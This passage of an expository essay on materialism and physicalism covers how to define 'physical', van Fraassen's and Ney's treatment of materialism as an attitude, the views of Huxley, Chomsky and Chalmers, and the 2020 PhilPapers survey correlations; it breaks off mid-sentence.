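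One objection is that physicists seem to say much more than this. They talk about mass, energy and electrons, and it is not obvious that anyone could translate all of it into talk of numbers, causes and laws. A physicist may care only about the mathematics of her model, but the definition has to apply to the things she is modelling.

The vocabulary may also be too broad. A dualist could write equations for souls, in which a pain doubles when a certain nerve fires twice as fast and then makes the soul move an arm. These equations would contain only numbers, causes and laws. A structuralist can answer that they express how strong the pain is and what it does, but leave out how it feels. This is a fair answer if a feeling is more than its place in a structure, but materialists and their opponents disagree about whether it is.

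Gyenis replaces the claim that everything is physical with a claim about theories: if scientists in any current field can tell two situations apart, physicists can too. He imagines two closed rooms with a woman in each, neither of whom has ever seen anything red. A beep sounds in each room, and a few minutes later a voice asks each woman whether her knowledge of red has changed since the beep. If one says yes and the other says no, their voices move the air differently, so the rooms differ physically. Gyenis argues that any difference found by a psychological measurement likewise comes with a physical difference.

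He also expects the claim to remain true as physics changes. Physicists have often given up the entities in their old theories, but he finds that they keep the ability to tell situations apart. Future physicists should therefore be able to draw every distinction that psychologists draw now.

Gyenis avoids both sides of the dilemma, but only by defending a thesis that a dualist can accept. He admits that dualism could be true, although he thinks we should have little confidence in a mental difference between two places if we cannot detect it with any empirical theory. The dualist in the pain laboratory, given his laws, does not believe in such differences either, and he too would expect the women to give the same answers if the rooms were physically alike.

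### Whether any definition deserves the name

In his 2010 book, Stoljar argued that no version of physicalism is both true and deserving of the name. He tested definitions by describing possible worlds and asking whether physicalism, as philosophers normally understand it, would be true there. If a definition implies otherwise, it defines something other than physicalism.

Stoljar allows that a thesis defining "physical" by the everyday properties of rocks might deserve the name "physicalism", but modern physics makes that thesis false. Looser definitions may give a true thesis, but one that doesn't deserve the name. In his main example, the "twin-physics world", everything depends on twin-mass, twin-charge and twin-spin, which are quite unlike our mass, charge and spin, although the world looks the same to the people in it. Physicalism seems true there, but it would be false if "physical"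 meant what appears in the true physics of our world. If the word instead covers whatever appears in the true physics of any possible world, it covers too much. In a world where souls move human bodies, a true physics would have to include souls, so souls would be physical.

Baltimore asks how Stoljar knows that physicalism is true in the twin-physics world, since it would be false there if twin-charge were a conscious property. Stoljar says that the twin properties are neither mental nor like any familiar example of the non-physical. But this describes them only by what they are not, and Stoljar criticises other people for defining the physical that way.

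Fiorese draws a more positive conclusion. Atoms, gravity, quantum fields and twin-charge seem to have nothing in common except that none of them is mental at bottom. The worlds in which philosophers judge physicalism false, such as the one with souls, all contain basic mentality. A negative definition therefore fits the judgements Stoljar relies on. The resulting thesis also deserves to be taken seriously as a claim about our world, because nobody has shown whether basic mentality exists here. This is probably the best account of what philosophers of mind have been arguing about, although it does not remove the difficulty about vital force.

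### Physics in the year 3000

The definitions lead to different conclusions in a case from Alyssa Ney, who argues in *Physicalism as an attitude* (2008) that physicalism is an attitude and not a doctrine. It is the year 3000, and physicists have had to add something irreducibly mental to their theory. Suppose they found tiny deviations in the movements of ions in nerve cells that mass, charge and the other known quantities could not explain. They introduced a new quantity and eventually agreed that it was the intensity of pain and did not derive from anything simpler.

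| What "physical" means | Materialism in the year 3000 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the physics of today | Refuted | The quantity is not in today's physics and does not depend on anything that is |
| Found in a finished physics | Confirmed | If the quantity stays in the theory, it is physical by definition |
| Found in a theory of the physical kind | Redefined | Someone has to decide whether a theory with feelings in it still belongs to the kind |
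| Of the sort that rocks and their constituents have | Refuted if only brains have the quantity, confirmed if rocks have it too | The examples settle what is physical |
| Not irreducibly or fundamentally mental | Refuted | The quantity is mental and derives from nothing simpler |
| Expressible in terms of mathematics, causes and laws | Confirmed if the equations capture all there is to pain, refuted if they do not | Only structure is physical |
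| Able to draw the distinctions that other sciences draw (the claim about theories) | Confirmed | The new physics can still distinguish whatever psychologists can |

If physicists added pain to their list of basic quantities, most people would probably say that the dualists had won. Anyone who defines the physical by today's physics would agree, but for a bad reason, because she would have to say the same if the new quantity were a kind of magnetism found only in copper. Under the negative definition or Wilson's ban, materialism would be false if pain were a basic quantity, but it would survive the discovery of the copper magnetism or of a vital force in oak trees.

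A materialist who defines the physical by a finished physics gets a stranger result, because whether a feeling is physical then depends on whether it affects anything. The new quantity got into physics because it moves ions. If pains were irreducibly mental but had no effects, as an epiphenomenalist believes, physicists would never need to mention them, so they would not count as physical.

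## Materialism as an attitude instead of a belief

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen (1995) argues in *Science, Materialism, and False Consciousness* that materialism is an attitude towards science, which materialists mistake for a theory of what the world contains. He therefore rejects an assumption behind all the definitions of "physical" above, that a materialist believes some thesis and only has trouble stating it.

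### Keeping the name while physics changes

Van Fraassen asks what would count as immaterial. Descartes thought that matter takes up space and that minds think. On that definition, the particles in Heinrich Hertz's mechanics would be immaterial, because they have mass but no size. The definition also implies that nothing can both think and take up space, and van Fraassen offers the philosopher Alvin Plantinga as a counterexample because he does both. Descartes would have said that Plantinga was two things, a mind and a body.

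A materialist might say instead that everything consists of elementary particles, but Newton's forces do not. When physicists replaced Newton's particles of light with Christiaan Huygens's waves in the ether, a continuous medium, it would have been strange to call this a defeat for materialism. Physicists later gave up the ether too, and materialists went on regarding the electromagnetic field as material. Van Fraassen also mentions a journal article, "Particles do not exist", which argues that the number of particles is as relative as left and right. He is sure that materialism would survive that as well.

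It is hard to see how materialists knew that each new thing was material. Physicists measure a force by its effect, which is how quickly it changes a body's momentum. Someone could consistently add that a spirit causes the change, and Newton left open whether the cause of gravity was material. Van Fraassen concludes that materialists have a skill rather than knowledge. They know how to retreat when science changes, because they keep the same attitudes while their theses change. The main attitudes are deference to science about what exists and a readiness to believe that present-day science is complete or nearly complete.

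A football supporter might say that she follows her team because of its eleven players. If she still follows the team after all eleven have left over the years, she was probably loyal to something other than those players.

### Place's hypothesis and Smart's definition

Place did make a definite claim, that sensations are brain processes, and he held that this is a scientific hypothesis. He agreed with Smart that philosophers have to settle what it takes for two things to count as identical. After that, he thought, scientists could investigate whether any brain process has the complexity of a sensation.

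Van Fraassen thinks this claim is too narrow to be materialism. Even if every sensation is a brain process, we still don't know what it is for a person to have a purpose, or for her sins to be forgiven, whereas "matter is all there is" was supposed to settle everything at once. He also doubts that materialists would give up materialism if the hypothesis failed. Suppose neuroscientists could not predict people's decisions from their brains, even in principle, and could only give the odds. Physicists are already in this position with radioactive atoms, because an atom's quantum state does not fix when it will decay, and this did not lead materialists to give up their view.

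The first point is a fair objection to anyone who presents Place's hypothesis as the whole of materialism. But unpredictable decisions are a weak test, because materialism allows for chance. A better test case would be two volunteers in exactly the same physical state, only one of whom is in pain. If researchers somehow established that, few materialists could reconcile it with their view as they did radioactive decay.

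Smart said that the world contains nothing over and above what physics postulates, including future physics. Van Fraassen replies, as in Hempel's dilemma, that Smart had no idea what future physics would postulate. If physicists forever replace each theory with one that denies the existence of what the last one postulated, Smart's definition even implies that nothing exists.

Smart also ruled out irreducible emergent properties, for instance in psychology. Van Fraassen points out that quantum physics is already holistic, in that it describes wholes whose states do not follow from the states of their parts. He thinks other materialists would accept this and call Smart old-fashioned. He is probably right about quantum physics, but it is much less clear that they would accept irreducible pains as readily.

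### Stances and false consciousness

Van Fraassen developed his view in *The Empirical Stance* (2002), where he rejects the principle that holding a philosophical position always means believing some statement (quoted in Egg, 2018, *Stances and Doctrines in Scientific Metaphysics*). In his view, a position can instead be a stance, a cluster of attitudes and commitments that may include some beliefs.

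In *Stance relativism*, Chakravartty (2004) explains a stance as a policy for forming beliefs. "Trust a careful experiment over a hunch" is one such policy. People can adopt it or drop it, but it is neither true nor false. The claim that people who follow it usually end up with true beliefs can still be true or false.

The idea also helped van Fraassen with his own position, empiricism. Empiricists often say that experience is the only source of information about the world. But they also say that nobody may rule out a factual claim in advance, so they would have to tolerate rival claims from the metaphysicians they oppose. Van Fraassen solved this problem by treating empiricism as a stance, which includes a policy of rejecting certain demands for explanation. According to Egg, van Fraassen distinguishes the two stances by saying that empiricists admire the methods of science while materialists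 defer to its content.

Van Fraassen attributes "false consciousness" to a materialist who thinks she is defending a theory when she is really expressing an attitude. The term comes from Marxism, where it describes people who misunderstand the real motives behind their ideas. She could avoid this by caring only about some definite claim and giving it up if it turned out to be false. Or she could hold the attitude without confusing it with a view of what the world is like, but he knew of no materialist who had done so.

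One of his examples is the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend, who defended materialism in 1963 using a simple atomism like that of Democritus. Van Fraassen takes this as a sign that the content of the thesis hardly matters to the dispute. Feyerabend's own explanation was different: if the crudest materialism could survive the objections, a subtler one would survive them more easily. But in a note added in 1980, he came close to van Fraassen's view. He wrote that a materialist language might give us scientific efficiency but would lose the associations between mental events and our emotions that the arts depend on, so choosing it is a moral choice.

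Van Fraassen wants to show that science does not rest on materialism, though he does not claim to have refuted it. He imagines a scientist who writes "Matter is all there is; God does not exist" on the first page of a notebook. By the last page, the content of that sentence has made no difference to the work, and its opposite would have made none either.

### Ney's resolve to follow physics

Alyssa Ney is a physicalist who agrees with van Fraassen about what physicalism is and sees nothing embarrassing in it. In the 2008 paper that contains the year-3000 case, she treated physicalism as an attitude, or an oath, to take one's list of what exists from physics alone.

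Ney describes the attitude more fully in *Physicalism, Not Scientism*. Physicalists are disposed to believe in whatever the best current physics describes, such as electrons and curved spacetime. They do not believe in things they have good reason to think physics cannot explain, such as immaterial souls. They also expect future physicists to explain more than present ones can. This attitude goes further than methodological naturalism because it guides what they believe in as well as how they investigate.

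Ney thinks that the attitude escapes Hempel's dilemma. A physicalist can take her list from current physics without believing that current physics is complete, and when physicists change their list, she changes hers. For example, the standard theory of particles included massless neutrinos until experiments in the late 1990s showed that neutrinos have mass. A physicalist could accept the correction without revising her physicalism. Ney adds that a physicalist need not believe that anyone will ever finish physics, since the money might run out or a climate catastrophe might stop the work.

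An attitude towards current physics is also easier to use than a thesis about a finished physics. Ney (2020), in *The Fundamentality of Physics*, argues that physicalism is worth defending because it motivates successful research, and that researchers cannot use a theory that does not yet exist. For example, a neuroscientist who wants to explain pain in physical terms can study ion channels today but cannot draw on a future physics.

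Some critics think this is a bad attitude because it leads people to believe things that physicists will later reject. Ney compares the physicalist to the author of a carefully researched book, who has good reason to believe each sentence in it but also to think that there is a mistake somewhere. She adds that new theories often explain the things old theories described instead of denying that they exist. This is a good defence of believing in electrons, but it does less to justify refusing to believe in what physics cannot explain. An author who expects to have made a mistake should also expect to have left something out, and dualists think that physics has left out pain.

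On Ney's account, a physicalist can believe that pains hurt even though physicists have not explained why, unless she has a compelling reason to think they never will. If dualists convinced her that the felt quality of pain is irreducible, she might deny that this quality exists. The dualist in the pain laboratory would find this perverse, because he would think that she had just learned of something physics leaves out and then, following her policy, denied that it exists.

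### Democritus, future minds and belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person can be a physicalist without Ney's attitude. Democritus and Lucretius were materialists, but they had no physics to defer to. A defender could say that "physics" here means a certain kind of theory, whether or not anyone has discovered it. But then, according to the encyclopedia, deferring to the theory is hard to distinguish from believing it.

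A looser attitude would suit the ancient atomists better. *The scientistic stance* (Ladyman, 2011) describes materialists as refusing to take "spooky" entities seriously, and Lucretius could do that even though he had no physicists to consult. But he would have needed some idea of what makes a thing spooky. If he thought a thing was spooky because it had a mind that did not depend on atoms, he was close to believing a thesis.

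Ney's attitude may also not be enough to make someone a physicalist. If physicists in the year 3000 add irreducible minds to their theory, a person who always follows physics will come to believe in them, and she does not sound like a physicalist. Ney replied that we could still criticise such people, since others with a different attitude might have reached the truth faster. She also argued that the physicalist and dualist attitudes could lead to the same list of what exists in some situation and still be different. According to the encyclopedia, both points may be true, but neither makes the person a physicalist. This seems right, since the objection was about whether she is a physicalist, not whether she is reasonable or has become a dualist.

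A better answer to the worry that deferring is only believing is that people can share a belief but have different policies for revising it. Ney uses "attitude" to mean such a policy. Suppose that two students in 1990 both believed that neutrinos have no mass. One believed it because physicists did, and the other had read it in a book and liked the idea. When experiments later showed that neutrinos have mass, only the first student changed her mind.

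However, people usually want a reason for a policy, and the reason is likely to be a belief. In Ney's later account, the attitude rests on the claim that physics offers explanations that cover more phenomena, trace further down what things are made of, and give more precise results than those of any other science. This is probably true, but a dualist can accept it and still think that physics does not explain pain. To justify rejecting irreducible pains, Ney needs to add that it is unreasonable to believe in what physics does not explain. She suggests an argument for this, and describes the connection between the claim and the attitude as work in progress.

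### Whether materialists would accept anything

Van Fraassen's case depends on the history of what materialists have accepted. Spurrett, who defends physicalism as an empirical hypothesis, thinks this history does not support such a broad conclusion. Materialists came to accept forces and fields, but if every change so far was consistent with materialism, this does not show that they would accept just anything.

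Suppose a baker says that nothing in his shop contains nuts. He can replace all his cakes every week and still say so truthfully. A customer would be wrong to conclude that the baker would say the same whatever he sold, because none of the new cakes has contained nuts.

None of forces, fields and radioactive decay seems to be fundamentally mental. Spurrett and David Papineau had earlier argued that non-mental causes are enough to account for every non-mental effect. Their claim would have been false if physiologists had found a mental force at work in a nerve or muscle, but they thought two centuries of physiology provided strong evidence against such a force.

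Van Fraassen could ask again how anyone knew that gravity was not mental. Perhaps nobody did, but a scientific hypothesis does not require certainty, and falling stones gave people no particular reason to suspect a mind. His case is stronger against Hobbes, who said that everything is a body filling a place. If fields are not bodies in that sense, Hobbes was wrong, and later materialists used his term for a claim he had not made.

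Priestley fits Spurrett's account better, since he gave up solid matter but never the claim that thought depends on the organisation of the brain.

### What a materialist and a dualist would disagree about

If materialism is an attitude, it seems only fair to treat dualism as one too. The materialist and the dualist in the pain laboratory would disagree about how to form beliefs about pain. She would defer to physicists about what exists, and he would give more weight to what people learn about pain by feeling it. Neither would be making a factual error like miscounting neurons.

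If materialism is an attitude, many familiar arguments against it would not apply. Plantinga, for instance, has argued against naturalism by asking how probable certain events would be if it were true. Van Fraassen thinks no such argument can succeed, because only a thesis can be true or make events more or less probable. A dualist who argues against materialism that zombies are possible would face the same problem. But if the materialist's position makes no claim about pain, it also cannot contradict what the dualist says about pain.

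Critics can still ask whether a stance is coherent. Chakravartty reports that van Fraassen considers it rational to hold any stance and beliefs that are free of logical inconsistency and incoherent probabilities. Van Fraassen compares adopting a stance to converting to a religion or a cause, but insists that people can debate their values rationally, as they do in ethics and politics.

Chakravartty is doubtful, though he is writing about empiricists and metaphysicians, not dualists. He observes that ethical arguments usually start from the opponent's own principles. For example, a critic of utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, looks for an action that it requires but that even a utilitarian could not approve of. If both sides already have coherent stances, neither can find such a conflict in the other's position, and each can only repeat what it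 values.

The dualist in the laboratory might still hope to find something. He could tell Ney's physicalist that her policy may one day require her to deny that pains hurt, which she may be unable to accept. She could ask him why he trusts measurement over appearances everywhere except in his own mind. Neither argument is decisive, but each starts from something the other person already cares about.

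Egg thinks that stances with more commitments are easier to criticise in this way. His example is James Ladyman and Don Ross, who claim to be both perfect empiricists and perfect materialists. Quantum mechanics predicts the odds of measurement results very accurately but does not define what counts as a measurement. Suppose a process much like a measurement happens while nobody is watching. If it has a single result, some physical states must change spontaneously, which Egg thinks an empiricist can hardly accept. If it has no single result, either observers change what happens, which contradicts materialism, or the world is full of unobservable mixtures of results, which an empiricist would hate.

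We can also judge a stance by its results. For Hempel, mechanism in biology was the view that physics and chemistry can account for living things. Ney, in *Two Physicalisms*, quotes his suggestion that it is best understood as "a heuristic maxim", advice to keep looking for physical and chemical explanations of life. Hempel thought this advice had worked very well and that vitalists could not match its record. But a dualist can follow the same advice about the brain. If a dualist and a materialist run the same pain experiments and make the same discoveries, those discoveries cannot show that the materialist's stance is better.

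They would also still disagree about whether someone physically identical to the volunteer could feel nothing, which is not a question about policy. If physicists listed pain among their basic quantities, a physicalist of Ney's kind would add it to her list and remain a physicalist. Smart and Lewis would presumably have admitted they were wrong, which they could do only because they had believed something about the world.

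## Scientific method without materialism

A scientist can talk like a materialist without believing what Smart and Lewis believed. In *On the Physical Basis of Life*, a lecture he gave in Edinburgh in November 1868, the English biologist T. H. Huxley traced thoughts to changes in molecules and then told his audience that he was no materialist. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher David Chalmers do not accept materialism either. The three men's reasons differ, but they all think that people should study the mind by the methods of science.

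### Huxley's materialist vocabulary

Huxley's subject was protoplasm, the semi-fluid matter inside living cells. He described it streaming through the stinging hairs of a nettle and creeping about as a white corpuscle in a drop of human blood. Every sample that chemists had examined contained carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Animals could turn one another's protoplasm into their own. Huxley expected to eat mutton to replace the protoplasm he lost by lecturing, and he noted that a lobster could eat him for the same purpose if he were shipwrecked. He concluded that all living things are made of basically the same stuff.

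Huxley then asked whether protoplasm needs anything extra to make it live. A spark passed through a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen produces water, which is quite unlike either gas. Chemists assumed that the properties of water result from its components, although they could not yet show how, and nobody supposed that something called "aquosity" had taken possession of the gases. "What better philosophical status has 'vitality' than 'aquosity'?" Huxley asked. He reasoned that if the life of a fungus results from its molecules, and human protoplasm is essentially the same, then his own thoughts must also be "the expression of molecular changes".

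The comparison with water is weakest at this last step. Anyone can watch water freeze or a fungus grow, but no one can watch another person's thoughts in the same way. Huxley himself had said earlier in the lecture that other people know someone's feelings only as movements of that person's body. The example of water therefore supports the view that thoughts depend on molecules in some regular way, which the dualist in the pain laboratory could accept, but it does not show that thoughts are nothing more than molecular changes.

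Huxley expected critics to call his conclusions "gross and brutal materialism", and he agreed that his terms were materialistic. But he thought that materialism as a philosophy involved a serious error. Following David Hume, he argued that "matter" is only a name for the unknown cause of our states of consciousness. A person who sees and touches a stone supposes that something causes these experiences, but the experiences do not reveal what it is in itself. "Spirit" is a name for something equally unknown. Huxley also denied that anyone observes necessity in nature. Unsupported stones have always fallen, which is an excellent reason to believe that they will fall, but nobody has observed that they must.

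Huxley thought the dispute between materialists and their opponents was like a question about the politics of the moon's inhabitants. If someone asked him that, he said, he would reply that he did not know, that nobody could find out, and that he would not trouble himself about it.

Huxley still recommended using materialist terms to describe the mind. He thought one could describe thought as a property of matter or matter as a form of thought, and that each description had "a certain relative truth". But the first connects thought with the rest of nature and encourages researchers to look for its physical conditions, which they can observe and may learn to control. For example, a doctor who describes a patient's confusion as a disorder of the brain can look for a physical cause. Huxley called the alternative vocabulary "utterly barren". He compared a scientist who moves from using materialist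 terms to believing in materialism to a mathematician who mistakes the x's and y's in a problem for real things. The mathematician's mistake does no harm, but Huxley feared that materialism could "paralyse the energies and destroy the beauty of a life".

Huxley's objection works well against Hobbes, who claimed to know what matter is and inferred that nothing else could exist. It has less force against a materialist who admits that she doesn't know the inner nature of matter and says only that minds depend wholly on molecules. Huxley could still reply that she has observed only that certain thoughts regularly accompany certain changes in the brain, and that "depend wholly" goes beyond this.

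### The word "agnostic"

In 1869 Huxley joined the new Metaphysical Society, a London club where clergymen, scientists and writers discussed religion and philosophy. According to Clark University's *Agnosticism*, members at an early meeting described themselves as Anglican, Roman Catholic and so on. Huxley had no label and felt like the fox in the fable who had lost his tail, so he made up the word "agnostic" as the opposite of "gnostic", a person who claims to know about mysteries such as God. The next year he read the Society a paper on whether a frog has a soul.

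People now use the word mostly about God, but it also describes what Huxley had said about matter and spirit in Edinburgh. He thought nobody could ever find out whether materialism is true, which is a stronger position than that of the agnostic in the pain laboratory, who has not decided. It is also harder to defend. His own example of something nobody could know was the politics of the moon's inhabitants, but people have since been to the moon and can say with confidence that it has no inhabitants. Huxley could answer that nobody can get past their own experiences to observe matter itself. But that answer relies on Hume's theory of knowledge, so his refusal to take sides depends on a philosophical view that materialists and dualists may both reject.

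Many of Huxley's contemporaries suspected that agnosticism was a cover for materialism, and Lenin later called it a "fig-leaf". A footnote that Huxley added to his 1868 lecture in 1892 gives the charge some support. He had said in the lecture that people need to believe that their volition counts for something in the course of events. In the footnote, he wrote that it would be more accurate to speak of the physical state that volition expresses. This is consistent with materialism, but also with epiphenomenalism, the view that the mind has no effects.

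The charge also assumes that anyone who keeps using a set of terms will come to believe in what they describe. But navigators have long plotted their positions as if the stars were fixed to a huge sphere turning around the earth, without believing in the sphere. Whether the success of materialist terms supports materialism is a separate question, and Huxley did not think it did.

### Chomsky on the missing concept of body

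Huxley argued from the limits of experience that nobody knows what matter is. The German philosopher Friedrich Lange, whose history of materialism appeared three years before the Edinburgh lecture, described how physicists had lost their earlier idea of matter. After Newton, he wrote, people got used to an "abstract notion of forces" that they only half understood. He considered this a turning point that separated later materialists from the "genuine Materialists" of the seventeenth century. In *Linguistics and Brain Science*, Chomsky (2000) quotes Lange with approval and draws a more radical conclusion.

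According to Chomsky, Descartes could state a fairly clear mind-body problem because he had a definite idea of body. He thought a body was a kind of machine, and he argued that no machine could do some of the things people do, such as using language in the normal way. Newton then showed that even the planets do not work like Descartes's machines, which destroyed the half of Descartes's theory that was about body. That leaves one world with many aspects, which Chomsky lists as mechanical, chemical, electromagnetic, optical and mental. People can still call it "the physical world", but he thinks "physical" only adds emphasis, like "real" in "the real truth".

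Hill (2014) explains in *Noam Chomsky's Critique of Materialism* that Chomsky objects to materialism because it has no clear content, not because he considers it false or contradictory. Chomsky therefore thinks its critics are as mistaken as its defenders. The doubter in the laboratory thinks something similar. Chomsky fully accepts the methods of science, however, and calls his position "methodological naturalism".

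Chomsky's model for studying the mind is the history of chemistry. In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Black advised his colleagues to accept chemical affinity, the tendency of certain substances to combine, as a first principle, and to put off explaining it until they knew its laws as well as Newton knew those of gravity. Chemists largely followed this advice and discovered a great deal without help from physics. In the early twentieth century, some distinguished chemists still held that their theories were only devices for calculating the results of reactions, because nobody could derive them from physics. After physicists transformed physics in the 1920s, Linus Pauling was able to unite it with chemistry. Chomsky calls this unification rather than reduction, since physics had to change before it could accommodate chemistry.

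He recommends the same patience about the mind. A linguist can describe the rules a speaker uses to form an endless variety of sentences, and can treat those rules as a state of the speaker's brain, without knowing how cells carry them out. Biologists can study how a bee finds a flower after watching another bee dance, although nobody knows how its neurons make this possible. If such descriptions do not fit current neuroscience, the neuroscience may need to change.

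This seems to be good advice, and everyone in the pain laboratory could follow it. But chemistry is an awkward example for someone who thinks that materialism has no content. A materialist in 1900 who claimed that chemical reactions depend wholly on the physical, without being able to say how, would seem to have been right. Chomsky could answer that she was right only because physicists later changed what "physical" covered. But if the physical is whatever is not fundamentally mental, her claim had a clear meaning all along. It would have been false if atoms had combined because they felt attracted to one another.

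Chomsky is less optimistic than Huxley, who thought that humans could discover the order of nature to a practically unlimited extent. Hill reports that Chomsky believes the mind consists of specialised faculties, each good at some problems and useless at others. A rat can learn many mazes but not one whose solution depends on prime numbers. People may likewise be unable to understand some features of the world, including features of their own minds. Chomsky regards such limits as a simple consequence of humans being animals.

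### Whether philosophers still have a question

In Chomsky's view, people working on the mind-body problem are doing ordinary science if they want theories that explain what minds do and hope these will one day connect with the rest of science. If they also want to establish that the mind is physical, he thinks that further aim is unclear, because nobody can say what they would have established.

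Stoljar's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an answer. It compares materialism with the Greek philosopher Thales's thesis that everything is water. That thesis raises the questions of what water is and how a loaf of bread would have to be related to water for Thales to be right. The entry treats the corresponding questions about materialism separately, and discusses how minds might be related to the physical before it says what "physical" means.

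Philosophers can ask whether the facts about pain follow from facts that leave out experience. A critic could object that it is pointless to study how minds relate to something nobody can define, but this question doesn't require a definition of body. It is not quite a question for ordinary science either, since the dualist and the materialist in the laboratory could agree on every experimental result and still answer it differently. The dilemma therefore seems to leave out a third possibility.

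Chomsky reasonably replies that the facts of chemistry did not follow from the physics of 1900 either. If facts about pain do not follow from anything in today's science, scientists may be missing something, and they cannot know what it is until they find it.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether experience is like chemistry. Chomsky quotes a 1929 argument by Bertrand Russell but puts the issue aside. Russell argued that a blind man could know all of physics, but a sighted person knows something the blind man does not, so this knowledge is not part of physics. He concluded that physicists can discover only the "causal skeleton of the world". If he was right, a revolution in physics like that of the 1920s would not help, because the blind man could learn the new physics too.

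Hill thinks this is the main weakness in Chomsky's position. Chomsky considers the mind only from the outside, as a linguist considers another person's speech, so he never makes good sense of consciousness. Hill would keep Chomsky's agnosticism about the nature of matter but combine it with a dual-aspect theory, according to which the mental and the physical are two sides of one underlying reality. This lets Hill take experience seriously, but he gives up some of Chomsky's caution, because a dual-aspect theory is a claim about what the world is like and not just a policy for investigating it.

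William Lycan criticises Chomsky from the opposite direction in *Chomsky on the Mind–Body Problem*. Lycan calls himself a "zealous Functionalist". Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles. Chomsky challenged several of functionalism's assumptions, even though, as Lycan notes, Chomsky's account of language as a kind of computation helped to inspire it. Lycan tries to answer the challenges one by one.

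Functionalism offers a way to state a mind-body problem without a concept of body. If pain is whatever plays a certain role, researchers can ask what plays that role in a human or an octopus, and "these neurons" is a clear answer. However, a functionalist need not be a materialist, because an immaterial soul might play the role in some creature. To claim that only physical things ever play the role, a functionalist has to use the word "physical", which Chomsky finds empty.

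Some materialists concede much of this. According to Hill, Jeffrey Poland is content with a "methodological physicalism", in which calling oneself a physicalist expresses support for the methods of natural science. Hill objects that this is little more than an attitude and makes no claim that could be true or false. He expects most physicalists to side with David Papineau, who says that physicalism is "an ontological doctrine rather than a methodological doctrine", meaning a claim about what things are made of.

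Papineau's usage seems better for most purposes. If supporting scientific methods made someone a physicalist, the dualist in the laboratory would be one, and so would Chomsky, who avoids the name because people would think he endorsed the doctrine. The attitude Ney describes, of following physics about what exists, at least excludes a dualist.

### Chalmers's basic laws

Chalmers thinks the mind-body problem has a clear meaning and that the materialist's answer to it is wrong. He calls his view naturalistic dualism. He argues that a complete physical account of the brain would explain what people do and say, but not why any of it comes with experience. He proposes to treat experience as a basic feature of the world, as physicists treat mass and charge, and to look for basic laws that connect it with physical processes.

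Chalmers suggests that a science of consciousness could develop as nineteenth-century physics did, by adding to the list of basic things. When physicists could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms, they added electric charge and electromagnetic forces to that list, and nobody thought they had abandoned science or begun to believe in magic.

In the pain laboratory, such a law might specify how pain intensity rises with the firing rate of certain neurons. The researchers could plot the curve as usual and still disagree about whether it reflects a law of nature, as Chalmers would say, or describes one thing in two ways.

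The comparison with electromagnetism is imperfect because Chalmers's laws are not supposed to interfere with the laws of physics. A physicist who left out magnetic forces would make false predictions about compass needles, but one who left out experience would predict the movement of every neuron just as well. A materialist may say that this removes the usual reason for adding something to the list of basic items. Chalmers can reply that scientists have to explain what they know to exist, and that a person with a burnt arm does not need to infer the pain from its effects. Both have a point, but Chalmers's reply gives a reason to include pain in a theory of the world without showing that pain has to be one of the basic items.

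Chalmers, like Chomsky, lists the mental alongside the electromagnetic. Chomsky leaves open how the aspects of the world will eventually fit together, but Chalmers thinks he can already rule out one way.

### What philosophers say in surveys

Huxley, Chomsky and Chalmers show that a person can accept the method without accepting the thesis. The best evidence of how common this is among philosophers comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget.

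Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take their survey. Of these, 6,112 worked in philosophy departments in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, and the rest worked elsewhere but had published in English. The survey was completed by 1,785 people, or 23 percent of those invited. Specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related fields were more likely to reply, so the respondents were not a random sample. Correcting for specialism and gender changed relatively few results by more than three percentage points, but Bourget and Chalmers could not correct for every source of bias.

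The main questions in the PhilPapers survey included "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" and "Metaphilosophy: naturalism or non-naturalism?" Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people should do it. *Survey Results* gives how many respondents skipped each question or did not know enough about it.

| | Physicalism about the mind | Naturalism in metaphilosophy |
|---|---|---|
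| Accept or lean toward it | 51.9% | 50.2% |
| Accept or lean toward the opposite | 32.1% | 31.1% |
| Other answers | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Skipped, or not familiar enough | 52 people | 236 people |

The percentages are very similar, but they do not show that the same people gave both answers. That requires the correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear connection. Bourget and Chalmers scored each respondent from −2 for rejecting a view to 2 for accepting it, and found a correlation of 0.62 between naturalism and physicalism, one of the strongest in the survey. In the 2009 survey, which covered fewer departments, the correlation between non-naturalism and non-physicalism was about 0.50, according to PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*.

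A simplified case shows roughly what a correlation of 0.62 means. Among respondents who took a side, about 62 percent favoured naturalism and about 62 percent favoured physicalism. If everyone had answered yes or no in those proportions, about 53 of every 100 philosophers would accept both views, 29 would reject both, 9 would accept only naturalism and 9 would accept only physicalism. About one naturalist in seven would therefore reject physicalism. The real answers were more finely graded, so these numbers are only an illustration.

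Religious belief may explain part of the connection between naturalism and physicalism, because philosophers who believe in God tend to reject both. Theism has a correlation of −0.52 with physicalism and −0.47 with naturalism. But by a rough calculation, holding theism constant lowers the correlation between naturalism and physicalism only to about 0.50.

Support for naturalism and physicalism has not always moved together. In a group of departments that Bourget and Chalmers chose for comparison with 2009, support for naturalism fell from 49.8 to 43.2 percent, while support for physicalism rose slightly, from 56.5 to 57.4 percent. More philosophers declined to choose between naturalism and non-naturalism, perhaps because they were less sure what "naturalism" meant. Support for non-naturalism also fell, so the change does not mean that philosophers turned against naturalism.

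PhilPapers gave undecided answers a neutral score, which also hides some people who accept the method without the thesis. Huxley would presumably have chosen "agnostic" for the question about the mind, and Chomsky might well choose "too unclear to answer". Both would be scored as halfway between a materialist and a dualist, though neither places himself anywhere on that scale.

The biggest difficulty is that the survey did not define "naturalism". Because the question was about metaphilosophy, some respondents probably took the term to mean that philosophers should use the methods or results of science. Others may have taken it as a thesis about what exists. On a separate question about which philosophical methods are most useful or important, 60 percent chose empirical philosophy. If naturalism were mainly a view about method, we would expect naturalists to favour this answer strongly. They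 did favour it, but the correlation was only 0.43, compared with 0.62 between naturalism and physicalism. Many philosophers who call themselves naturalists therefore seem to mean a thesis about what exists, so the survey probably makes scientific method and materialism look more closely connected than they are.

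## Whether science gives reason to believe materialism

Naturalism and materialism go together in surveys, but this does not show that one is a reason to believe the other. For that a materialist needs an argument. Stoljar sets out a simple one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

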